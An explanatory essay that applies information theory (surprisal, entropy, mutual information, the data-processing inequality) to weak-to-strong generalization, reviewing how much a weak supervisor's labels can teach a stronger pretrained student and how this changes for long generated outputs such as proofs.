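# How much information supervision carries: class labels and long generated outputs

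## Bits, surprise, and a weak supervisor with a strong student

In machine learning, supervision is the training signal that indicates which outputs are good. It can come from a person, a test suite or another model, and it can be as short as a single "yes" or as long as a ten-page worked solution. Information theory, which Shannon (1948) founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measures how much information a signal carries in bits. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Using bits, we can ask how much a short signal contributes to a long, complicated output, and how much of that output must have come from what the model learned earlier.

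### Weak-to-strong training

The question matters most when the supervisor is less capable than the model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of a future system that writes a million lines of very complicated code, and argues that no human supervisor could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so the paper proposes a stand-in. A small language model, the weak supervisor, learns a task from correct answers and then labels new examples, making some mistakes. A much larger model that has already trained on a vast body of text, the strong student, trains on those labels. A separate copy of the large model trains on correct answers, to show how well the student could have done.

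The hope is that the student outperforms its supervisor. In the original experiments it nearly always did, though it usually fell well short of the ceiling. Burns and colleagues measure success by the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has closed half the gap.

The student is trained to agree with the supervisor, including its errors. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, prove that the difference between the student's error and the supervisor's error is at most of the order of the square root of their disagreement. A student that reproduces the weak labels perfectly therefore performs exactly as well as the supervisor. A student can do better only by departing from those labels, mostly where they are wrong. Burns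 and colleagues expect that this will often happen, because a model that can write complicated code, for example, should already have some internal representation of whether the code follows the instructions. On this view, the supervisor only has to indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task calls for, rather than teach a new one.

### Four measures of information

The surprisal of an event is the number of bits a receiver gets from the news that it happened. If the receiver gave the event probability $p(x)$ beforehand, then

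$$s(x) = -\log_2 p(x).$$

News that a fair coin landed heads carries 1 bit. News that a fair die landed on six carries $\log_2 6 \approx 2.585$ bits. For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, "heads" carries only 0.152 bits and "tails" carries 3.322. Language models train on this same quantity. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, the standard training loss on a label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, which is also the length of the shortest code for that label under the model's predictions. (Papers often use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.)

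Entropy is average surprisal, the amount of news a receiver should expect before the event:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die has 2.585 bits. The bent coin has only 0.469 bits, because tails carries a lot of information but comes up too rarely to make up for the frequent heads, which carry little. A signal with $k$ possible values has an entropy of at most $\log_2 k$ bits, and it reaches that maximum only when the values are equally likely.

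Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable tells, on average, about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy that remains in $X$, on average, once the receiver knows $Y$. Someone who learns only that a die landed on an even number goes from six possibilities to three, from 2.585 bits of uncertainty to 1.585, so parity tells 1 bit about the face. Or suppose a friend watches a fair coin toss and misreports it one time in ten. After the report the listener faces the same odds as with the bent coin, 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the report was worth $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. Among the properties that *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) lists, mutual information is never negative, is zero only when the two variables are independent, and is symmetric. Symmetry has a useful consequence. Since $I(X;Y)$ also equals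 $H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, a signal $Y$ can never tell more about anything than its own entropy.

Relative entropy, or KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), is the average extra surprisal of a receiver who uses probabilities $Q$ when the right ones are $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

A gambler who mistakes the bent coin for a fair one gets 1 bit of surprisal per toss, 0.531 bits more than the average of 0.469 for someone who knows the coin's odds. Mistaking a fair coin for the bent one adds 0.737 bits on average, so the order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. The extra 0.531 bits equals the value of the friend's report because the report moves the listener from fifty-fifty to ninety-ten, and mutual information is the average size of such moves, measured by KL divergence. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) gives an equivalent formula, in which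 mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of two variables from the distribution they would have if they were independent.

Under these definitions, a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit on average, but an individual label can provide more. Donoway and colleagues call the one-bit limit a common confusion, since one label may settle which of many rules governs a task, and they are correct about individual labels. If, for illustration, 1,024 rules are equally likely and exactly one of them answers "yes" to some question, a "yes" has a surprisal of 10 bits and eliminates all the other rules. But a "yes" has a probability of only 1 in 1,024, and a "no" eliminates a single rule and has a surprisal of about 0.0014 bits, so the label provides about 0.011 bits on average. The best question splits the rules evenly, 512 against 512, and its label always provides exactly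 1 bit. The paper's own measure of what a model absorbs from training also stays within the one-bit limit for two-way labels, because it assigns a single example at most the logarithm of the number of possible labels.

### The same message, different receivers

The number of bits a message carries depends on who receives it, because all four formulas use the receiver's probabilities. "The die landed on six" carries 2.585 bits to someone who knows nothing about the result, 1.585 bits to someone who has already heard that the number was even, and none to the person who rolled the die and saw it land.

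Donoway and colleagues turn this into a procedure. Alice has the labels for a set of examples, Bob has only the examples, and both hold identical copies of a model. Alice sends the labels one at a time in a code built from the model's current predictions, and after each label both copies train on it identically. The number of bits needed for each label is its surprisal under the model at that moment. If the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.99, Alice needs about 0.015 bits; at 0.5 she needs 1 bit, and at 0.01 she needs 6.6. The number of bits needed to send the same labels can therefore differ greatly between models.

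How much a student learns from labels also depends on what the student can represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the weak supervisors have the same mean squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one case, which is better than its supervisors, and 6 in the other, which is worse. The result depends on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in directions the student can represent, because the student inherits those errors and filters out the rest. The theorems cover students that are linear in their training labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, so the numbers do not transfer to that setting. The two cases still show that a supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine how useful its labels are.

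A mathematical statement is either true or false and no chance is involved, so the probabilities here are the student's degrees of confidence. A reasoner with unlimited time could work out the answer and would gain nothing from a label, but a real student that gives "true" a probability of one half gains a full bit.

### The data-processing inequality

Suppose the friend from the coin example passes the report to a second friend, who also garbles one message in ten. The second report is wrong 18% of the time, and its mutual information with the coin has dropped from 0.531 bits to 0.32. Nothing the second friend does to the message, however clever, could have raised it. That is the data-processing inequality. If the truth $T$ reaches the student $M$ only through the supervisor's signal $S$, then

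$$I(T;M) \le I(T;S).$$

The student cannot learn more about the truth than the signal contains. By the chain rule, the information in a pair of variables is the information in one plus whatever the other adds. $I(T;S,M)$ therefore equals $I(T;S)$, because $M$ adds nothing about $T$ once $S$ is known. It also equals $I(T;M)$ plus a term that cannot be negative, so $I(T;M)$ cannot exceed $I(T;S)$.

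This looks like a proof that weak-to-strong training is impossible, since a student could never know more than its supervisor's labels convey. The catch is the word "only". A pretrained student has a separate route to the truth, namely everything it absorbed before the supervisor sent anything. Write $K$ for that earlier knowledge, including the text of the question itself. The chain rule and the inequality together then give

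$$I(T;M,K) \;\le\; I(T;K) + I(T;S \mid K) \;\le\; I(T;K) + H(S).$$

After supervision, the student has at most the information it had before plus the entropy of the supervision signal. This bound allows a strong student to finish far ahead of a weak supervisor, provided the student had a lot of information to begin with.

The middle term, the information in the signal for someone who already has $K$, can be larger than the information in the signal alone. For example, a supervisor's whole message might be "the opposite of what your textbook says". This gives no information to a reader who lacks the book and has no idea how reliable it is, but it settles the question for a reader who has the book. The middle term still can't exceed $H(S)$, which is at most one bit for a two-way label.

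Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a case in which most of what the student needs comes from the first term. Their student is a small neural network that must find one direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and pretraining has already narrowed the search to a subspace of $s$ dimensions. The number of weak labels it needs grows as $s^{3/2}$, regardless of $d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $s = 100$ (illustrative, with constants and logarithmic factors left out), that is about 1,000 labels, while a learner without this pretraining needs at least on the order of 10,000. The theorem assumes that pretraining has narrowed the search and does not explain how it does so. Burns and colleagues caution that the human-written text their models were trained on probably included many of the test tasks in some form, so $K$ may have been unusually rich, and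 skills beyond any human may be harder to elicit.

### A statement and its proof

Two tasks about the statement "infinitely many prime numbers leave remainder 3 when divided by 4" illustrate how short and long supervision compare.

- Task (a): is the statement true? The answer is a class label, a choice from a short fixed list, here "true" or "false".
- Task (b): prove it. The answer is a text of, say, 500 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time.

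For task (a), the supervisor's signal is as large as the student's output, and a correct label gives the student the whole answer. For task (b), a supervisor that judges the output "true" or "false", or "good proof" or "bad proof", sends at most one bit, while the student has to produce 500 tokens in the right order. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a receiver that knows only the vocabulary needs $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits for each token, or about 8,300 bits for the text.

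The argument to test is that a student trained on a label must supply nearly all of a proof from what it already knows. A label carries about one bit and a proof takes thousands, and the data-processing inequality implies that longer training on the label cannot make up the difference. On this argument, a weak supervisor's label helps only if the student already knows enough to produce the proof, because the label just points to something already there.

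People who train language models by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task and is rewarded for success, discuss a similar argument. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) credits it to Toby Ord and Dwarkesh Patel. Pretraining gets a signal from every token, while a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit for an attempt that may last hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to the essay, such training still often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, because the few bits are specific to the task and are enough when the starting model is only a few bits away from the behaviour in question. The essay is labelled speculative and does not measure that distance, but it does identify the figure of 8,300 bits as the weak point in the argument above.

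That figure is the surprisal of one particular text to a receiver that knows only the vocabulary. A pretrained student knows much more than the vocabulary, and any valid proof will do. The relevant number is therefore the chance that the student, before any supervision, writes a valid proof in one try.

The label side of the comparison is also imprecise. Training uses thousands of labels, and a thousand two-way labels can carry up to a thousand bits, some of which may help the student learn how to write proofs in general. But one bit per label is the maximum. If the supervisor cannot tell whether the statement is true and guesses with even odds, its label has one bit of entropy but zero mutual information with the truth.

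## What a class label tells a strong student

A two-way label gives the student at most one bit of information, and usually less. The amount depends on how evenly the classes split, how often the supervisor makes mistakes, and how much the student already knows.

### What one label carries

A label that picks one of $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits. This limit grows slowly, to 3.3 bits for ten classes and just under 10 for a thousand. If 90% of the correct answers in a yes/no task are "yes", a perfect label carries only 0.47 bits on average, because a student that always guessed "yes" would already be right 90% of the time.

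Mistakes reduce the figure further. If the two classes are balanced and the supervisor flips each label at random with probability $e$, the label carries $1 - H(e)$ bits, where $H(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. The friend who misreported one toss in ten was the case $e = 0.1$. At an error rate of 30%, $H(e)$ is 0.88, so a supervisor that is right 70% of the time provides 0.12 bits per label. A coin flip is right 50% of the time and provides none. For small $\varepsilon$, a supervisor that is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ provides about $2.9\,\varepsilon^2$ bits per label, so halving its edge over guessing leaves a quarter of the information. With both a 90/10 class split and 30% random errors, a label carries 0.04 bits.

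Many experiments use soft labels, which state the supervisor's probability for each class ("yes, 80%") instead of a bare choice. If a supervisor is right 90% of the time on half of a set of balanced yes-or-no questions and guesses on the other half, its plain labels are right 70% of the time and carry 0.12 bits each to a student that cannot tell the two halves apart. If the supervisor also reports its confidence accurately, the student gets 0.53 bits from each question in the good half and nothing from the rest, which averages 0.27 bits, more than twice as much. A soft label can contain more than one bit, since a probability with three decimals has about a thousand possible values, but at most one bit can be about the answer to a balanced yes-or-no question. The rest concerns something else, such as the supervisor's habits or the general rule behind the task.

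A label also carries less information for a student that can already predict it. If the student is 99% sure of its answers, and is right 99% of the time when it is that sure, a perfect label carries 0.08 bits on average and a label with 30% random errors carries about 0.005. If a label with that error rate contradicted the student, a student that weighed the evidence properly would lower its confidence only from 99% to about 97.7%. Ordinary training doesn't take the error rate into account. The loss on the contradicting label is 6.6 bits, and training pushes the student toward it just as hard, whether the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time or never.

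### How labels add up

Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely rules determines the right answers for a task, and the student must identify it. This takes $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 9.97$ bits. A perfect two-way label supplies at most one bit, so the student needs at least 10 labels, and 10 are enough only if each question splits the remaining rules roughly in half. If the supervisor flips 30% of its labels at random, each label supplies at most 0.1187 bits, so the student needs at least $9.97 / 0.1187 \approx 84$ labels.

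| Random error rate | Bits per label, at most | Fewest labels that could single out one rule in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 344 |
| 49% | 0.0003 | about 34,500 |

These are minimums, and a simple method needs more. Suppose the student gets labels on randomly chosen questions, any two rules agree on half of the questions, and the student keeps the rule that matches the most labels. With 30% random errors, 233 labels are enough to find the right rule with 95% probability, by the Chernoff bound, which limits how likely a wrong rule is to match as many labels by chance. So if mistakes are random, a few hundred noisy labels can replace ten perfect ones, and the student can identify the rule even from a supervisor barely better than a coin flip, given enough labels.

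### When the errors are systematic

The table assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are independent, but weak supervisors usually make systematic ones. A supervisor that misreads negations or prefers longer answers, for instance, will make the same mistake on similar questions. The student can learn a lot about the supervisor from a thousand labels on such questions, but no more about the correct answers than it could from the first few.

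Suppose a strong student considers two explanations of the labels it sees. In one, the labels follow the truth, with 30% random errors. In the other, they follow a shortcut ("the longer answer is correct"), with 5% random errors. If the supervisor actually uses the shortcut, and the shortcut agrees with the truth 70% of the time, each label takes on average 0.88 bits to encode under the first explanation and 0.29 under the second. Each label is therefore about 0.6 bits of evidence for the shortcut. Even if the student initially considered the truth a million times more likely, a 20-bit advantage, the shortcut would overtake it after about 34 labels. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, makes a similar point about weak-to-strong training. It says the data are stronger evidence for the weak model's heuristics than for the correct answers, but the student can still outperform the weak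 model because its prior favours the correct answers.

To test the difference, Burns and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of questions from SciQ, a set of science questions. Each supervisor could use only some of the features in that representation, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor's mistakes exactly. It largely did so, and hardly improved on its supervisors. When they replaced the supervisors' mistakes with randomly flipped labels at the same error rate, the student scored far above the accuracy of the labels it had trained on. In further tests with ordinary fine-tuning, the results varied enormously when they kept the error rate constant and changed only which labels were wrong. The wrong labels were either random, on the longest questions, or on the questions where a well-trained strong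 model was most confidently correct.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the weak supervisor's opinion, which the student could copy to match its training labels. The student then closed 0.2% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, down from roughly 20%.

### Pointing to a concept and teaching one

The rule-finding example treated all 1,000 rules as equally likely, but a pretrained student would not. If the student already gives the right rule a probability of one in eight, identifying it takes 3 bits, which means three perfect labels, or at least 26 if 30% of them are wrong at random. If the student gives the right rule a probability of only $2^{-1000}$, the labels must supply 1,000 bits, which takes at least 1,000 perfect labels or about 8,400 noisy ones.

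When the student lacks only a few bits, people describe the labels as pointing to a concept, or eliciting it. When it lacks many, it has to learn the concept from the labels. The difference is one of degree, but it matters for a weak supervisor. To elicit a concept, the supervisor's labels only need to be right often enough to favour that concept over others the student finds plausible. A supervisor that has to teach a concept it doesn't understand has little to offer, because its labels mostly add its own mistakes.

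Burns and colleagues argue that the supervisor need only elicit what the student knows. For that to work, the right concept has to rank near the top of the student's prior, and ahead of "whatever my supervisor would answer". Their experiments mostly provide evidence about whether it does.

### The 2023 experiments

The models came from the family of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task.

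"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" converted 22 standard language tests of common sense, ethics, sentiment, inference and similar skills to yes-or-no questions. Both answers were about equally common, so guessing scores about 50% and a correct label carries at most one bit. The weak supervisor trained on correct answers for half of each dataset, then produced soft labels for the other half, and the student trained on those labels.

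In the chess task, a model had to give the best move in a puzzle position, and the label was the single move the weak model had chosen. If a position has about 30 legal moves, the label can carry up to about 5 bits, the most of the three tasks.

The last task was reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train an assistant. The label was again binary, but it applied to a pair of complete responses written for ChatGPT users.

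| Task | Share of the gap closed by ordinary training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| Language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% |

The number of bits in the label does not explain this pattern. Chess labels can carry several times as much information as the others, yet for a given supervisor, larger students closed a smaller share of the gap on chess and a larger share on the language tasks. Some chess students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Weak labels can easily hurt a student trained to copy its supervisor, though they could not hurt one that weighed evidence correctly.

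Burns and colleagues found other evidence of copying. On the language tasks, a student that stopped training at the best possible moment closed 15 percentage points more of the gap than one that trained to the end, though they could only identify that moment by using correct answers. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then dropped before it had seen all of the weak labels once. This fits the calculation above, in which the first labels point to the right concept and later ones increasingly describe the supervisor.

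But students imitated the supervisor less than that calculation would suggest. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to express. Burns and colleagues regard this as a reason for caution, because a future model trained on a great deal of human writing may predict human mistakes very easily.

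They also tried giving the student's own answers more weight. Their confidence loss trains the student toward a mixture of the weak label and the student's current answer rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, their own answer made up as much as 75% of the mixture. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap closed on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the method was slightly worse than ordinary training. It crudely corrects the problem with the 6.6-bit loss by penalizing a confident student less for contradicting the weak label. But it only helps if the student's confident answers are usually right, and in the test that stated the supervisor's opinion in each question, it raised the average share closed to only 4.6%.

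Other improvements depended on the task. On chess, training a series of students of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before, gave better results than training the largest student directly on the weakest model's labels. This helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, the student did better by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points if it first trained on the text of the responses without any preference labels. This gave the student no information about which responses people prefer, but it made the student more familiar with the material, so the same weak labels were more useful.

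### Was it elicitation?

Several of the results support the claim that the labels mostly pointed to what the student already knew. With the largest models, a prompt that contained an instruction and five correctly labelled examples did about as well as full fine-tuning on many of the language tasks. Five two-way labels carry at most 5 bits, and most of the remaining information must have come from the instruction, the example questions and pretraining. (Later work has measured more carefully how little supervision pretrained models need.)

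Fine-tuning on flawed labels from a weaker model also made the correct answer easier to read from the student's internal representation. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple linear classifier on the strong model's final layer, and it was right 72% of the time on average. When the strong model had first been fine-tuned on the weak labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time. A model fine-tuned on correct labels was right 82% of the time.

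Because the models may have seen the tasks in some form during pretraining, Burns and colleagues also ran a test with images. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label 40,000 pictures. AlexNet has 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The students were linear classifiers on top of DINO models, which learn from images without category labels. One student reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% with correct labels, and a larger one reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9%. DINO had evidently learned to tell many of the categories apart without being given labels.

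The chess results fit less well. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy puzzles with correct labels, the models improved on average but did no better on hard puzzles than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Either the models had no further skill on hard puzzles to elicit, or training on easy puzzles elicited the wrong skill.

The ceiling in these experiments is also hard to interpret. Burns and colleagues treat the score of a strong model trained on correct labels as a measure of everything the model already knows, but the model can also learn new things from thousands of correct labels. Part of the gap between student and ceiling may therefore be knowledge that the student never had, which no elicitation method could recover.

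### EleutherAI's replication

The GPT-4 models were private, so it mattered whether the effect would appear in other models. EleutherAI tested this with two openly available models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. It used the same language tasks plus two additional datasets. All models were nearly perfect on four datasets, so the effect could not be measured there. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21.

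EleutherAI's attempts to improve on this were mostly unsuccessful. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small and could plausibly be due to chance ($p = 0.135$ on one test and $0.079$ on another). This is consistent with the 2023 result, where the large gains came from much bigger gaps between student and supervisor. EleutherAI also tried relabelling the training data with the student's own answers and training a fresh student on them, dropping the examples where a simple classifier disagreed most with the weak label, and using other loss functions, but none of these helped consistently.

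EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. This is possible, but failing to find a better method is weak evidence that none exists, and the result applies to only one pair of models. EleutherAI's practical conclusion is better supported. Results differed so much between datasets that anyone relying on weak supervision would need some trustworthy labels to check whether it had worked.

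### Why the student can beat its supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, for one class of problems, the student's gain is at least as large as its remaining disagreement with the supervisor. The problem is regression, where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference. The student has a fixed representation of the inputs and picks, from a set of possible functions, the one closest to the supervisor's labels. If the true function is in that set, then

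$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit},$$

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels after training. For example, if the supervisor's error is 5 and the student's best fit still differs from its labels by 2, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof treats each function as a point. The student can only reach points in a region that doesn't contain the supervisor's function. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. If the region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to any other point in the region meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The true function is in the region, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum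 of the squared distances from supervisor to student and from student to truth. The student thus discards the part of the supervisor's error that it cannot express and inherits the rest.

A student's disagreement with its labels is a good sign only if training pushed the student to match them and it couldn't, because a student that ignored its labels would also disagree with them.

The convexity condition excludes ordinary classifiers, because converting a network's scores into class probabilities makes the set of possible functions non-convex. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed this condition and the assumption that the student can represent the true function. Their inequality has the same form plus an extra term, and it holds for averages over many training runs rather than for a single student. The extra term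 is zero when the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the supervisors that might have produced that student. A student that has averaged out the quirks of its particular supervisor therefore gains the full misfit. For the loss that classifiers normally use, the analysis also supports confident student predictions, consistent with the effect of the confidence loss on large models.

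Neither theorem shows how bad a supervisor can be. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) constructed a case in which the supervisor can be almost useless. It trains on a small set of correct labels and ends up close to 50% accuracy on two-way questions. The student trains on a much larger set of the supervisor's labels. As the problem grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if there are enough of these labels and stays at 50% if there are too few. In some cases, the same student would have failed if trained directly on the small set of correct labels.

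In terms of bits this is possible because many labels with a tiny edge can add up. It is more surprising because the errors are not random: the student in this model can represent the supervisor's rule exactly, so it could copy all of them. It escapes because its pretrained features emphasise the true direction, the combination of features that decides the right answer, more strongly than the supervisor's do. The supervisor's errors are spread thinly across a huge number of other directions. Training strengthens the emphasised features first, so the small amount of truth in each label accumulates while the errors stay diluted. The student's accuracy depends on the ratio $\lambda$ of accumulated truth to accumulated noise:

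$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan \lambda.$$

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The theorem also holds only up to a certain number of weak labels, and Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating its supervisor once the labels far outnumber the student's features. A student with the same features as its supervisor gains nothing, so the student's advantage comes entirely from the features it learned in pretraining.

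*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different analysis, in which the student also learns new features during training. The task has an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that it shares with many other tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy part. The student learns the easy part from the supervisor's labels and retains the hard part from pretraining. This is close to pure elicitation, since the student uses the labels to identify the task and supplies the hard part itself.

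Moniri and Hassani also describe a gain that does not require the student to have extra knowledge. If the supervisor used too little regularization (a penalty that keeps a model simple) and so fitted noise in its training data, a student with a stronger penalty can smooth some of that noise away. If the supervisor's penalty was already at or above the best value, the student cannot improve on the supervisor this way. So a student that outperforms its supervisor does not necessarily have knowledge the supervisor lacks.

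### Choosing a supervisor

The two cases from Li and Cai showed that accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value. Their main result makes this exact for students that are linear in their labels. In the simplest such case, the student's gain over its supervisor equals the supervisor error it filters out minus the error it would make even with correct labels. For example, if the supervisor has an error of 5, and the student filters out 4 and would have an error of 1 with correct labels, the student's error is 2. If the student filters out only 1 and would have an error of 2 with correct labels, its error is 6, which is worse than the supervisor's.

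This affects how to combine several supervisors. The usual methods give more weight to supervisors with smaller errors. Li and Cai prove that this can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, relative to the lowest error the student could reach. A supervisor with a large error that the student would filter out may be more useful than a more accurate one whose mistakes the student would adopt.

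Li and Cai show that training many students and comparing them cannot identify the right supervisor from weak labels alone. They construct two worlds in which two supervisors give the same labels and the resulting students are identical, but the truth is different. In one world the student's error is 3 lower than the first supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. No procedure that sees only inputs and weak labels can distinguish the worlds, however many labels it has. This is the strongest form of the problem with systematic errors, because the supervision lacks the information needed to tell the worlds apart.

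The missing information is small, however, and a limited number of correct labels can supply it. The number of correct labels needed to choose weights for $m$ supervisors grows at most in proportion to $m - 1$ and doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation. Predicting whether the student will beat its supervisors can take even fewer correct labels. In simulations with 256 such comparisons, 749 correct labels were needed when the comparisons were independent, but only 100 to 110 when they were all effectively the same. The simulations used artificial data, and Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and usefulness diverge in practice.

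### Why these results do not cover long outputs

All of the theorems assume that the supervisor's labels exist before the student produces anything. A supervisor who judges a proof or a program has to respond to whatever the student wrote, so the student's own behaviour determines what there is to label. (What such a supervisor needs to know is a separate problem.)

Regression's notion of error doesn't transfer well to long outputs such as proofs either. In regression, a student close to the truth is nearly right, and the average of two good answers is usually a good answer. But two valid proofs of the same statement may have no sentence in common, and a text halfway between them is probably not a proof. The set of acceptable outputs is therefore not convex, and the distance between the student's proof and the supervisor's is weak evidence of whether either is correct. Xu and colleagues drop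 the convexity assumption but still compare the student's answer with a single correct answer for each input. Most of the other results also need a student that is linear in its labels or keeps its representation fixed.

In Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments, chess was the only task in which the student generated its answer, and the answer was one move. They list complicated generative tasks as future work. Their most successful method, the confidence loss, would need changes first, because it sets its cut-off so that half of the examples in each batch count as "yes". They note that this is practical only when there are few classes, and a 500-token proof has no short list of classes.

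## The length of an output and the information needed to produce it

The argument that a label cannot specify a proof is based on counting the proof as about 8,300 bits, but "the information in a proof" can mean several things. Depending on the meaning, a 500-token proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 contains anywhere from thousands of bits to almost none.

| Quantity | What it measures | Size for the 500-token proof |
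|---|---|---|
| Raw length | Bits needed to write down any 500 tokens | about 8,300 |
| Text surprisal | How unexpected this exact text is to a good language model | roughly 600 to 1,250 |
| Surprisal of success | How unexpected it is that the student writes any valid proof | about 10, if one try in 1,000 succeeds |
| Algorithmic information | Length of the shortest program that prints the proof | little more than the length of a proof checker |

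### Raw length and text surprisal

The raw length of an output is 16.6 bits per token. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, use this as the uncompressed size of a model's response. They point out that it is an upper bound, because it treats every token as equally likely at every position. In real text, the next token can be easy to predict, as it is after "there are infinitely many prime".

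Text surprisal accounts for this by adding up the surprisal of each token given the ones before it. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured it with four openly available models. With thousands of characters of context, English text carried less than half a bit per character. One of the models averaged 4.79 characters per token on web pages, which puts the surprisal below 2.4 bits per token, or 1,200 bits for 500 tokens. A short text carries somewhat more information per token, because surprisal keeps falling as the context grows. Poems were also much less predictable than web pages.

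Text written by language models is also easy to predict. Rinberg and colleagues compressed such text using the predictions of a small model, Mistral-7B. Conversations about science and mathematics shrank to 15% of their raw length, or to 9% after they fine-tuned the small model on similar conversations. Solutions to competition mathematics problems shrank to 7.3%. At these percentages, the 500-token proof would have a text surprisal of about 1,250, 750 or 600 bits. Formal proofs may carry more information per token. *Lean Census* (2026) gives 6 to 9 bits per token for code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, given Lean's main library. But tokens of Lean source code are not the word fragments that language models use, so the figures are not directly comparable.

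Much of the surprisal in a proof's text has nothing to do with mathematics. Rinberg and colleagues had the model rewrite its competition solutions as briefly as possible, keeping only enough to infer the answer. The rewrites were about a quarter as long. They were harder to predict per character, but their total compressed size was still only about half that of the originals, so roughly half of the original bits had encoded material that a reader could do without.

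### Any acceptable proof will do

One proof of the statement about primes starts by assuming that there are only finitely many such primes, $p_1, \dots, p_k$. The number $4p_1 \cdots p_k - 1$ is odd and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so its prime factors cannot all leave remainder 1. At least one leaves remainder 3 and must be on the list, but then it would divide 1, which is impossible.

This proof could have opened with "assume, for contradiction" or "suppose", its primes could have been named $q_1, \dots, q_k$, and the explanation of the step about remainders could have come before or after the step. If a proof has 100 places where two wordings are equally good and equally likely, it has $2^{100}$ valid versions. The text surprisal of each version includes 100 bits that only distinguish it from the others.

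Write $A$ for the acceptable set, all the outputs that would count as correct for the task, and $p(y)$ for the probability that the student writes output $y$ before supervision. The student's prior success rate is

$$\alpha = \sum_{y \in A} p(y),$$

and the surprisal of success is $\log_2(1/\alpha)$. If one try in 1,000 succeeds, this is 9.97 bits. For any acceptable output $y$, text surprisal then splits into two parts:

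$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p(y)} = \log_2 \frac{1}{\alpha} + \log_2 \frac{\alpha}{p(y)}.$$

The surprisal of a proof's text is the surprisal of getting any valid proof plus the surprisal of getting this valid proof rather than another. If the text's surprisal is 1,200 bits and the student produces a valid proof once in 1,000 tries, the first part is about 10 bits and the second is about 1,190. A supervisor who would accept any valid proof can ignore the 1,190 bits.

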